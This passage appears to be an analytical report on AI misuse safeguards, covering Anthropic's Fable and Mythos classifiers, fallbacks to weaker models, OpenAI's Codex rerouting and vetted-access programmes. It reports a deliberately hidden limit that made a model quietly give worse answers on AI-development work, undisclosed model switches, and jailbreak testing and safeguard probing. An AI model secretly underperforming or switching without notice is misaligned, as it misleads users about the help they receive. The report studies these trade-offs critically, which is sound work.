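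Anthropic still had reasons to make that trade. Leaving a known bypass open invites people to look for worse ones, and the company was negotiating the model's return with a government that had just restricted it. But a publicised bypass puts a developer under strong pressure to make its filters stricter, while a thousand programmers who each lose a few minutes put it under very little pressure to loosen them.

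#### Fewer biology fallbacks in August

For biology, by contrast, Anthropic announced an update on August 7 that had reduced fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. The company had rewritten the constitution behind the classifier to describe harmless uses in detail, asked inside and outside experts for comments, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. Users could now expect help with interpreting laboratory results, understanding symptoms and studying biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

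The improvement was uneven. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the fallback, which by then went to the newer Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. If fallbacks fell from 1,000 to 150, a student asking about cell structure might stop seeing them, while a virologist might notice no change.

It is also unclear how much safety Anthropic gave up. The company says the new classifier is better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones and still "generally" triggers on harmful content and dual-use research. That wording suggests a better classifier more than a higher threshold. The share of harmful requests each version missed would show how much safety was lost, but the announcement includes only the fall in fallbacks.

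#### A wider margin with fewer mistakes

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. In *Claude Fable 5.1*, an article on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, Kelly cites Anthropic's figure that its coding agent, Claude Code, now has about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Kelly concludes that customers now have to do the missing screening themselves. That follows only to the extent that the lost interventions were stopping something dangerous, and many probably weren't.

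According to the system card, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin because the new model was better at hacking, yet it expected significantly fewer false positives than Fable 5 had produced at launch.

The new model was better at hacking, which is a good reason to be more cautious near the boundary between harmless and harmful requests. In one test, models tried to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Without safeguards, the new model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 221 for its predecessor and 131 for Opus 5.

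Two other changes probably explain how false positives could still fall. One is a better classifier, which can put fewer harmless requests in the band even when the band is wider. Anthropic checked this on a sample of security-related conversations from older Claude models. Another language model picked out the purely defensive ones, and Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. However, the sample came from people using models with looser safeguards, who may have made different requests than Fable users who already expected to be blocked.

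Fable 5.1 also changed the policy. It lets everyone search source code for flaws, but not compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which most commercial software is distributed. Defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the binary, so the rule treats the type of code as a rough sign of which one is asking. This is a better sign than a claim to be authorised, which anyone can type. But the rule still blocks a researcher who wants to check a purchased product for flaws and doesn't have its source code.

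The policy change makes the 60% figure hard to interpret because the figure measures interventions, not mistakes. Fable 5 was meant to block some searches of source code that Fable 5.1 is meant to allow, so the number of interventions would fall even if the classifier were no more accurate. The distinction hardly matters to programmers, who get their answers either way, but it means the figure doesn't prove that classifiers have become more precise.

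#### What stayed blocked

Biology didn't change in September, since Anthropic gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page for customers, lists what continued to trigger a block or fallback:

- offensive security work, such as building exploits, malware or attack tools
- a large fraction of dual-use biology, including virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design
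- attempts to copy the model's abilities by distillation
- a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips

The page advises against using either model for professional biology research. It also warns people doing routine security work to expect high fallback rates, a useful caveat to the 60% figure.

The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its stored memory of earlier conversations, so a document attached to a biologist's innocent request could trigger one. If the biology classifier stops a request before the model writes anything, Anthropic still charges for it, to make coordinated attacks on the safeguards more expensive. It doesn't charge for cyber requests stopped at the same point.

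Anthropic justifies the difference by saying that its false-positive rates are lowest for biology, distillation and language-model development. That may well be true, but the company counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier wasn't meant to make it. The classifier is meant to block dual-use virology, so when it stops a vaccine researcher, the block counts as correct, and she would still get no answer from Fable even if the false-positive rate in biology fell to zero.

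Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 9, 2026) describes the same arrangement. Fable 5.2 has strong safeguards in both areas, and organisations doing biomedical or security work can apply for Mythos 5.2 through recently expanded access programmes.

### Compared with having no model at all

Anthropic's defence of the wide margin is that the alternative in June was no release. Its argument has five premises:

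1. Fable 5 could give an attacker significant uplift in biology.
2. In June, Anthropic had no filter that could reliably separate dangerous biology from the harmless kind.
3. Building one would take weeks or months.
4. A very broad filter was ready and would stop the dangerous requests.
5. Most customers seldom ask about biology.

If these hold, an early release with a broad filter helped most customers and left biologists no worse off than a delay would have.

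The first premise rests mainly on Anthropic's own assessments, which are more cautious than its announcements might suggest. Anthropic judged that the model underlying the slightly stronger Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Helping someone make a known weapon is bad enough to justify a low threshold, as long as the help provides real uplift.

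Events support the second and third premises. The narrower biology filter reached customers just over eight weeks after the launch, and it worked only for health, education and clinical questions. If Anthropic had waited for a filter good enough for professional research, nobody would have had Fable 5 in June, July or August.

Reasonable evidence supports the fourth premise too, at least for hacking. Participants in an external bug bounty spent over 1,000 hours testing and found no universal jailbreak (one that unlocks a whole class of harmful requests), though Britain's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. These results don't show how much of the protection came from the width of the margin, and a narrower one might have held up nearly as well.

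The fifth premise is easiest to accept for the average customer, but it doesn't help a professional biologist. She got a better model for writing, and for programming if her files didn't set off the filter. For her biology work, she got Opus 4.8, which Anthropic already offered. She was no worse off, since she could ignore Fable, but that is a low standard for a company that describes biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity to do good. In the formula for setting a threshold, V is much larger for someone developing a drug than for someone checking a homework answer. If the classifier can't distinguish between them, the model's developer has to pick one threshold for both.

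The argument's main weakness is that it treats early release with a broad filter and no release as the only choices. Anthropic could also have given approved biologists access on launch day. It planned an access programme for them but expected to open it only in the following weeks. Biologists therefore have a stronger complaint about Anthropic releasing the model before opening the programme than about how broad the filter is. That complaint isn't decisive, because checking applicants takes staff and time.

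The comparison with no model also becomes a weaker justification over time. It justified blocking questions about symptoms and laboratory results in June, because no better filter existed, but it couldn't have justified the same blocks in September, when one did. For the dual-use biology that remained blocked, Anthropic has to keep showing that it can't separate researchers from attackers by any acceptable means.

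### Holding back the model for everyone

In November 2026, Anthropic chose to delay new models, an option it had rejected in June. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that the company had "recently paused the general release of new frontier models" and pushed back some launches. The pause is meant to last until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, which it found were not yet good enough for more capable models.

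Johnson's article partly conflates this release pause with another delay that Amodei announced in the same essay. Lotz (2026) distinguishes them in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. The other delay, of at least six weeks, applies to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Anthropic wanted that time mainly to protect the next model's weights and improve its alignment. Only the release pause resulted directly from inadequate filters.

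Under the reasoning from June, Anthropic could have released the new models with a still wider margin. The passage that Johnson quotes doesn't explain why it chose not to. A wide enough margin may have blocked so much ordinary work that the models were hardly worth selling. Or the problem may have been one that a wider margin couldn't fix. Lowering a threshold catches requests that look slightly suspicious, but it does little against a jailbreak that makes a dangerous request look entirely innocent. In that case, blocking many more harmless questions could still have left the models unsafe to release.

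The pause makes every customer wait, including programmers and lawyers who would seldom have triggered the filter. They lose whatever improvement the unreleased models offer over Fable 5.2, which nobody outside the company can easily judge. Because they see no refusal or fallback notice, a test that counts false refusals would record no loss.

Anthropic loses as well. Amodei called the delays to release and internal use costly. About the separate delay to pretraining, he wrote that six weeks is very substantial when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By the same reasoning, the company probably had much to gain in June from launching Fable 5 with a crude filter instead of waiting "weeks or months" for a better one. Its argument for the early launch may still be right, but this incentive is a reason to check the premises carefully.

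The pause may change very little for a professional biologist without special access. If the new models had come out with the same restrictions as Fable 5.2, her virology questions would have gone to a weaker model anyway.

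## Requests answered by a weaker model or with hidden limits

A developer that won't let its best model fully answer a request can still give the user a weaker answer. A weaker model can respond, either with a notice to the user (a disclosed fallback) or without one (an undisclosed switch). Under a hidden limit, the model the user chose responds, but the developer has deliberately made its answer worse.

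| What the user gets | What it costs | Whether the user can notice |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed fallback | The difference in quality between the two models | Yes |
| Undisclosed switch | The same difference, plus time spent wondering what went wrong | Sometimes, from the speed, the style or the logs |
| Hidden limit | Whatever help the developer held back, plus confidence in the other answers | Hardly ever |

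The line between a partial answer and a hidden limit isn't always sharp. OpenAI trains its models to answer some risky questions only in part, and a user may not realise what is missing. But that training is meant to provide as much help as is safe, whereas a hidden limit is meant to give users less help than they think they are getting.

### Fable's fallback to Opus

In Anthropic's own apps, when Fable 5's filters flag a request, the newest Opus model answers it, and the user sees which model answered. According to Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, the company's main programming interface (API) blocks flagged requests by default and returns a reason. Companies that build products on Fable have to switch on fallback or write their own. Someone using one of those products may therefore get an error message where a user of Anthropic's app would get an answer from Opus.

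TechSpot quotes Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, as calling fallback the best choice for getting the most value out of Fable 5.

How much quality a user loses in a fallback depends on how far apart the two models are. In the launch scores that R&D World (2026) collected, Fable 5 solved 80.0% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and Opus 4.8 solved 69.2%. A programmer whose harmless request was sent to Opus 4.8 would still usually get a working answer. The gap was much wider for writing exploits, where Anthropic found the underlying model far ahead.

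Anthropic also wrote at launch that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task. Longer tasks give the filters more text to flag, so fallback to a weaker model is most likely in the kind of work where Fable 5's lead is largest.

The gap in ability between the main model and the fallback can also close. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1 on most tests. A customer still using Fable 5.1 in November might have lost nothing if a request fell back to Opus 5.5, although Opus has its own safeguards.

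### OpenAI's rerouting of Codex users

OpenAI began rerouting requests in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming assistant Codex. The company couldn't rule out that the model could automate serious cyberattacks, so it took precautions as if the model could. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor in which a fast classifier picks out anything related to cybersecurity and a second model then reasons about whether the exchange is dangerous. OpenAI used the results to send some high-risk traffic to a less capable model, which Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026) identifies as GPT-5.2.

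OpenAI set the monitor to catch as much as possible and accepted more false alarms. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, only 37.1% of the user prompts and 24.1% of the model's answers that it flagged were really high-risk or harmful. These shares could be higher on ordinary traffic, where most cases are easier, or lower, because dangerous requests are rarer there. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) warned on launch day that the safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while the company adjusted its classifiers.

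#### Switches without a notice

At first, at least some of this rerouting happened without disclosure. In *Ask HN* (2026), a Hacker News post, a user with a paid Pro plan described working with GPT-5.3-Codex on February 12 until it suddenly became much slower and felt different. The user turned on detailed logging and found that GPT-5.2 had produced the answer. A later comment in the thread reports that the problem returned even after identity verification.

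A user in the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* pasted a message, apparently from OpenAI, saying that the company planned to add notices to all its Codex products. By the end of April, Vaughan could describe both a notice inside the product and the model's name in the API logs.

Early on, a bug made OpenAI's system wrongly flag some users for suspected cyber abuse. OpenAI appears to have fixed it soon afterwards. Without a notice, those users had little chance of working out the cause, because a software bug, a justified flag and an overloaded server would all have made the assistant seem slow and worse than usual.

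OpenAI had already tried quietly switching models in ChatGPT in September 2025, to protect people in distress rather than to stop attackers. The system moved individual messages on sensitive or emotional topics to another model. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that users couldn't turn the feature off and that many paying customers resented it. Their complaints were much the same as those from Codex users, who had also chosen one model and got another.

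#### Rerouting a whole account

According to Vaughan, OpenAI could respond to repeated flags by sending all of an account's requests to GPT-5.2 until the user verified their identity or the restriction ended. An engineer whose security tests had repeatedly triggered the monitor would then get the weaker model even for unrelated work, such as laying out a web page.

OpenAI judged accounts as well as single requests because a serious cyberattack is a long operation, and an attacker can split it into steps that each look harmless. The pattern of requests over time may reveal an attack even when no single message does. But a security engineer's work can produce a very similar pattern. In the system card, OpenAI called account-level enforcement "a relatively coarse-grained tool" and expected the monitor to flag some valuable work.

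Vaughan cites complaints from programmers whose work had little to do with attacks. One was tidying up a user interface when OpenAI's system flagged them in April. These complaints show that mistakes happened, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them because satisfied users don't file complaints.

#### From rerouting to waiting

OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from Codex subscriptions, according to a thread on its user forum. With GPT-5.6, the company changed what happens after a flag. OpenAI explains on a help page that the user waits while an automated system runs an additional check, then gets either the answer or a message that the content can't be shown. She may also be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models without telling her.

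A flagged user now mainly waits longer instead of getting a worse answer, and she can choose to accept lower quality to save time. After many risky-looking requests, though, OpenAI may still temporarily check every request from the account, including those unrelated to security or biology.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, two specialised models that the company offers through its API. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may suspend a business customer's access to the model instead of rerouting requests. If the customer has given each end user a separate identifier, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise, the whole organisation may lose access because of one user's activity.

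### One model with and without its safeguards

Mythos is the same model as Fable with fewer safeguards, so comparing the two measures the loss directly. The Terminal-Bench tests in the table give an AI agent tasks to complete through a computer's command line.

| Test | Version of the model | Mythos | Fable | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 5 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
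| SWE-bench Pro | 5 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 0.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 5.1 | 60.9% | 55.8% | 5.1 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 5.2 | 75.3% | 74.6% | 0.7 |

The rows come from different tests, so they don't show a trend. The safeguards barely affected general programming. They had a larger effect on Terminal-Bench, probably because some command-line tasks resemble security work. Anthropic says the gap on Terminal-Bench-Science reflects tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Without that explanation, a gap of less than one point could be chance.

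#### What a small gap can hide

The 3.7-point gap is an average that includes many tasks the filters never touched. According to Digital Applied (2026), Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 partway through 20.9% of its Terminal-Bench trials. If Fable did as well as Mythos in the remaining trials, its success rate in the trials with a fallback was about 18 points lower than Mythos's (3.7 ÷ 0.209).

This drop is larger than the two models' overall scores would suggest. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% on the whole test, only 5.3 points below Mythos 5, so replacing Mythos with Opus in a typical fifth of the trials should have lowered the score by about 1.1 points. Perhaps the filters fired on tasks that Opus is especially bad at, or Opus struggled to take over another model's half-finished work. Opus's own safeguards may also have interfered.

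The result changes again if a blocked task counts as zero. That is the right way to score an API customer who hasn't switched on fallback and doesn't retry the task. Assume again that Fable matches Mythos whenever the filters stay quiet:

- If Mythos would have solved every blocked task, Fable's score falls to 88.0 − 20.9 = 67.1%.
- If Mythos would have solved every task that wasn't blocked, Fable's score is 100 − 20.9 = 79.1%.

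The true figure would be between the two, and even the higher one is below Opus 4.8's 82.7%. On work like this, the customer would have done better with the older model, which cost half as much. With fallback on, Fable 5 did slightly better than Opus 4.8.

The same arithmetic makes the 5.1-point gap on Terminal-Bench 4.0 ambiguous. If blocked tasks score zero, then out of every hundred tasks, the safeguards blocked about five that Mythos would have solved. If Opus takes over blocked tasks and solves some of them, the filters must have interrupted more than five. A score is much easier to interpret when the developer also publishes how often the filters fired and what happened next.

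Independent rankings have the same problem. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis put Fable 5 at the top of its index, four points ahead of Opus 4.8, with fallback to Opus switched on. That score measures a mix of two models, so it is fair for a typical customer but not for one whose work sets off the filters every day.

#### Specialists

An average test score, like an overall false-positive rate, can hide a specialist's loss. If the filters block all four molecular biology tasks in a test of 100, the average falls by at most four points. The average also doesn't show which tasks matter most, and losing one step in the middle of a drug project may hold up all the steps after it.

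A Fable score on specialist work would be the most useful comparison for specialists, but Anthropic's results for version 5.2 include only the Mythos score on two cybersecurity tests and one protein design test. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic tested without safeguards, is the nearest stand-in for what a Fable user might get after a fallback.

| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Opus 5.5 without safeguards |
|---|---|---|
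| CyScenarioBench (multi-stage cyber operations) | 76.3% | 67.6% |
| CVE Rediscovery (finding known software flaws) | 89.6% | 81.3% |
| Designing proteins that bind to a target | 85.1% | 82.6% |

These gaps are surprisingly small, especially in protein design. A biologist would lose little if the fallback model answered such requests freely. But the public version of Opus has safeguards, so her actual loss could be far larger. A Fable user who asks for help with an exploit might get a worse answer from Opus or none at all, and the table doesn't show which.

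### Hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that gave users no notice and involved no second model. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card passage, in which Anthropic said it had limited the model's effectiveness on requests aimed at developing frontier language models, such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips. The possible techniques listed were prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

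Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limits would have weakened the answers to roughly 30% of their requests (0.03 ÷ 0.1). Companies that train AI models probably send much more than average, which would make the share smaller.

The purpose was only partly to prevent misuse. Anthropic worried about speeding up other developers who might build dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. But those developers aren't attackers, and many of them compete with Anthropic. One heading in the system card refers to "competitive use safeguards". Like the classifier against distillation, this case counts only tentatively as a safeguard against misuse.

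#### The objections and the reversal

Researchers began objecting within hours of the June 9 launch. Goldman (2026) collected the reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it appalling to lose access by underhand means to the best models for his work. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who leads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else, which would increase the imbalance of power.

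Anthropic changed the policy by the next day. A spokesperson apologised, telling Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." Flagged requests about frontier AI development now visibly fall back to Opus, as those about biology and hacking already did. API customers get a reason for the refusal. By June 11, Anthropic had also rewritten the passage in the system card.

#### Anthropic's dilemma

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's explanation of its original choice:

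1. Users can probe a visible safeguard, because each notice reveals something about where the limit lies.
2. A visible safeguard therefore has to be robust, which takes time to get right.
3. An invisible safeguard can be narrower, because users learn much less from testing it.
4. A narrow safeguard hits few harmless requests, and Anthropic could ship it quickly.

A developer that shows users where it blocks requests has to block more of them as a safety margin, so honest users get more false refusals. Anthropic accepted this when it switched to showing its blocks, and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

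The argument doesn't fit well with Anthropic's other safeguards. People who want a biological weapon have at least as much reason to probe a filter as a rival AI company has, yet Anthropic made its biology filter visible from the start. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert asked why AI research couldn't have a visible classifier too. Probably Anthropic hadn't finished one. If so, its options in June were a hidden limit, a crude visible one or a later launch.

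#### Why a hidden limit casts doubt on every answer

Lambert's deeper objection was that he could no longer trust the model in his own field. He described a model that becomes less intelligent without the user being told as "categorically misaligned AI". This loss of trust also affects answers that Anthropic left alone, so the 0.03% figure doesn't capture it.

Suppose a team developing AI models sends 10,000 requests (the figures are invented). A hidden limit would weaken 30 of the answers, while a broader, visible limit would send 300 of the requests to Opus. The visible limit interrupts ten times as many requests, but the team knows which 300 to redo by other means. With the hidden limit, the team has to check all 10,000 answers or accept that 30 are bad without knowing which. If a new training method then performs poorly, the team may drop a good idea because the hidden limit made the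 model write mediocre code for it.

Careful teams already check AI models' work for mistakes, but checking works best against errors that vary from one attempt to the next. A deliberate limit on one subject may weaken every attempt in the same way, so that repeated failures look like evidence against the idea itself.

Hidden limits also remove a way of correcting mistakes, because users can't report false positives they can't see. Only Anthropic could therefore have checked its expectation that there would be very few. Users do complain about visible fallbacks, and complaints were partly how people outside the company knew how broad the other filters were.

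The critics have the better argument when customers need to rely on what they get. Later events also suggest that Anthropic overestimated the drawbacks of making the limit visible. The company has said that language-model development is one of the areas where its false-positive rates are lowest. It published no rates, so this is weak evidence, but it casts some doubt on the idea that a visible limit had to be much cruder.

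Lambert praised the quick reversal but thought it did not fully repair the broken trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. Howard's complaint about power also applies to the visible version, because a researcher who is told she has been given the weaker model still doesn't get the stronger one that Anthropic's staff can use.

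## Full capability for approved users only

In an access programme, a developer vets people before they ask anything, because a filter based only on text can't distinguish a penetration tester from a criminal. Once the developer has approved the tester, the model can help her with work it blocks for the public.

The company behind a model can check a user's claim to be a defender, which the model can't do itself. The company can ask for a passport or a professional certificate, monitor what the person does afterwards and withdraw approval if she abuses it. Honest users are then wrongly refused less often, but they have to submit documents, wait for approval and give up some privacy, and some of them aren't approved.

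### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself chose the members of its first programme for Mythos models. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on April 7, Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

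Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 others that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits to pay for everyone's use. On June 2 it announced about 150 more members in over fifteen countries. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) lists power, water, healthcare and communications companies among the new members, and cites a Financial Times report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had access.

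That brought the total to roughly 200 organisations. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that making cyber safeguards both strong and precise enough was a major challenge, and that no developer it knew of had yet built sufficiently robust ones. A week later it launched Fable 5 with strong but imprecise safeguards, and Glasswing members received Mythos 5 instead.

### Applying to the Cyber Verification Program

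Defenders outside those 200 organisations have to apply. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program at first loosened the cyber safeguards only on its Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6 the company added Mythos 5.1 and divided the programme into three tiers, with existing Glasswing members moving to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for applicants, gives these terms as of December 2026:

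| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
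| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Red Team reviews currently take longer than two weeks because of high demand. The page gives no count of approvals or rejections, so the Glasswing figure is still the known number of organisations with Mythos access.

Only paying customers can apply. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* explains that a contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images of the ID and selfie. Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, but doesn't keep copies. A company applies once, through an administrator, and also supplies its legal name, address and registration number.

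Anthropic asks for more evidence as the work gets more dangerous. For Defense Access, a company must attest that its staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys, the codes that let programs use the model, at least every seven days. Red Team Access also requires background checks and company-controlled devices. A penetration testing firm needs a public credential, such as a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. A smaller firm without one must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and show a redacted piece of recent work or a client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for the Specialized tier with the US government, and applicants must show which tasks they can't do in the tier below.

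Approval covers work on the member's own systems. A firm that does security work for clients needs separate approval for each service, and its clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose customers can prompt the model themselves.

By default, Anthropic keeps records of members' conversations and has people review what its automated systems flag. It can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees a breach of its policies. A member also loses access in every workspace for as long as it exceeds its limit on approved users. Every administrator in Anthropic's developer console counts towards that limit, so a company with 26 administrators would exceed the Specialized limit before adding any testers. Rejected applicants can keep using the public models and reapply after seven days.

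Every tier still prohibits mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops responding), physical damage, extortion, election interference and anything the user openly says is malicious. The biology safeguards also stay on. Anthropic warns that members may still be refused help with work their tier allows, because approval loosens the filters but doesn't remove them.

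### Access for biologists

Biologists had to wait longer for a programme of their own. In August, Fable 5 was still unusable for professional biology, and Anthropic had only promised to build a way for vetted researchers to get access. On September 1, twelve weeks after Fable 5's launch, *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that Anthropic, with the US government, had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program. Other scientists still couldn't enrol, but by the release of Mythos 5.2 in November they could apply to Anthropic.

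Members get Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards, but all other safeguards stay in place. A scientist who also runs penetration tests on her laboratory's network would therefore need approval under both programmes. Anthropic's announcements don't include the number of scientists admitted or the waiting time.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is narrower still. It is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. Biologists outside these institutions remain subject to the standard safeguards, which OpenAI acknowledges can cause "high friction" for researchers with beneficial projects.

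### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its cyber programme in February 2026, alongside GPT-5.3-Codex and two months before Glasswing. OpenAI described it as a pilot based on identity and trust, with a separate invitation-only programme for security researchers who needed more capable or more permissive models. The company also committed $10 million in credits to defensive work. Approved users still couldn't steal data, create malware or run destructive or unauthorised tests.

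The programme now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue approval applies to a particular user or service, project, model and product, so an engineer can't carry it over to her next project. Red requires separate approval, and OpenAI warns that neither a verified identity nor Blue access is enough to use its specialist models. To use GPT-6 Cyber, a customer also has to list the internet addresses it will connect from. OpenAI's description of the tiers doesn't include waiting times or admission figures.

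A user can also lose access because a colleague sets off the monitor, since OpenAI may suspend a whole organisation that hasn't given each end user a separate identifier. The suspension lasts seven days unless the customer persuades OpenAI's support staff to end it sooner.

The rule makes sense because OpenAI knows the company that pays, and that company knows its own users. But the rule makes the customer responsible for telling those users apart, and a small firm that overlooks one setting risks a much longer interruption than a false refusal would cause.

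### Documents and delay

Applying for access takes much longer than dealing with one false refusal, but a user only has to apply once. Suppose, for illustration, that applying takes three hours and each false refusal wastes ten minutes. A user would have to avoid 18 false refusals to make up the time spent applying. A full-time security analyst might meet that many in a month, but a programmer who thinks about security twice a year never will. Access programmes are therefore most useful to specialists, and people who do security work only occasionally still get false refusals.

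techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a blog post from November 19, is one such person's account. A senior product engineer asked Claude Code whether the engineer's own product had any security problems that were easy to fix. It found one that needed a single changed line, and then a safeguard stopped the work. The engineer knew about the verification programme but objected to waiting several business days, sending in a passport and giving up any exemption from data retention, all with no guarantee of approval. An open-weight model confirmed the flaw, helped to fix it and checked the fix.

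This is one person's experience, and the post doesn't say exactly which request set off the safeguard. Anthropic says its public models can review code and fix known problems without special approval, so if Claude refused the one-line change, that was a mistake by its own standard. But the engineer also wanted proof that an attack would work, which falls under Defense Access. Some of the objections have also weakened since October, when the company aimed to make a decision within seven business days. Its target for this tier is now two days.

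One application can cover many people at a company, since Defense Access has no default limit on users. But an administrator has to submit it, and that administrator may never have seen a refusal. An employee who gets blocked can't apply separately for the same company account.

### Who doesn't get in

An honest applicant may be turned down for reasons they can't change. According to the October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company may reject an organisation because of the laws of the country where it operates, the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to other uses, or the risk that a government could force the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police.

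These are sensible concerns, but they have little to do with an applicant's own conduct. A hospital security team in a country with intrusive laws may be less likely to get approved than one in Ohio that does the same work.

Individuals and small firms also have trouble qualifying. A penetration tester who applies as an individual can get only Defense Access, which doesn't cover penetration testing. She could register a firm, but without a public credential, the firm would need a second certified tester and a year's history. To work for clients, she would also need separate approval for her service. Eligibility can depend on the cloud provider too. Amazon Bedrock, which rents out models from several companies, doesn't yet support the human review that Anthropic requires, so its customers can join only if they have an exemption from data retention.

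Rejection also hurts a company commercially. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) observes that competitive advantage in the industry used to come largely from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. Two of Glasswing's launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products. A rival that had to wait for approval might have lost customers to them, however good its staff were.

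### Data retention

A security team's conversations with a model may contain the team's source code and a list of flaws it hasn't fixed, which would be useful to an attacker. Many companies therefore have zero data retention agreements, under which the AI provider doesn't keep prompts and answers. According to *Cyber Use Case*, Anthropic's application form in April 2026, organisations with such an agreement weren't eligible for the verification programme.

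The 30-day retention rule that Anthropic introduced in June applies by default to everyone who uses a Mythos model. For customers who object, the company developed a system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps prompts and answers in cloud storage that the customer controls and runs automated monitoring on them there. By default, the customer's staff, rather than Anthropic's, review anything the monitoring flags. Anthropic developed the system with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026.

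It still wasn't generally available in early December. Until it is, organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep that exemption inside the verification programme. The engineer was therefore wrong that applicants lose every exemption, but a company without one has to accept retention.

Storage at the customer's end should work well against a single dishonest employee at an honest bank. It is weaker if the customer is the attacker, because the attacker's staff would review the alarms about their own conduct. Anthropic would have to rely on the automated monitoring and on having vetted the organisation properly. This arrangement suits large companies with a reputation to lose better than it suits a two-person firm.

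OpenAI's approval for Trusted Access doesn't automatically include zero data retention. Customers with zero retention keep more of their confidentiality, but they face extra checks on individual requests, which can cut off an answer halfway through.

### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic doesn't know much about who its users are outside its access programmes, and in June this led it to suspend two models for everyone. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from both, including those inside the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a stricter filter.

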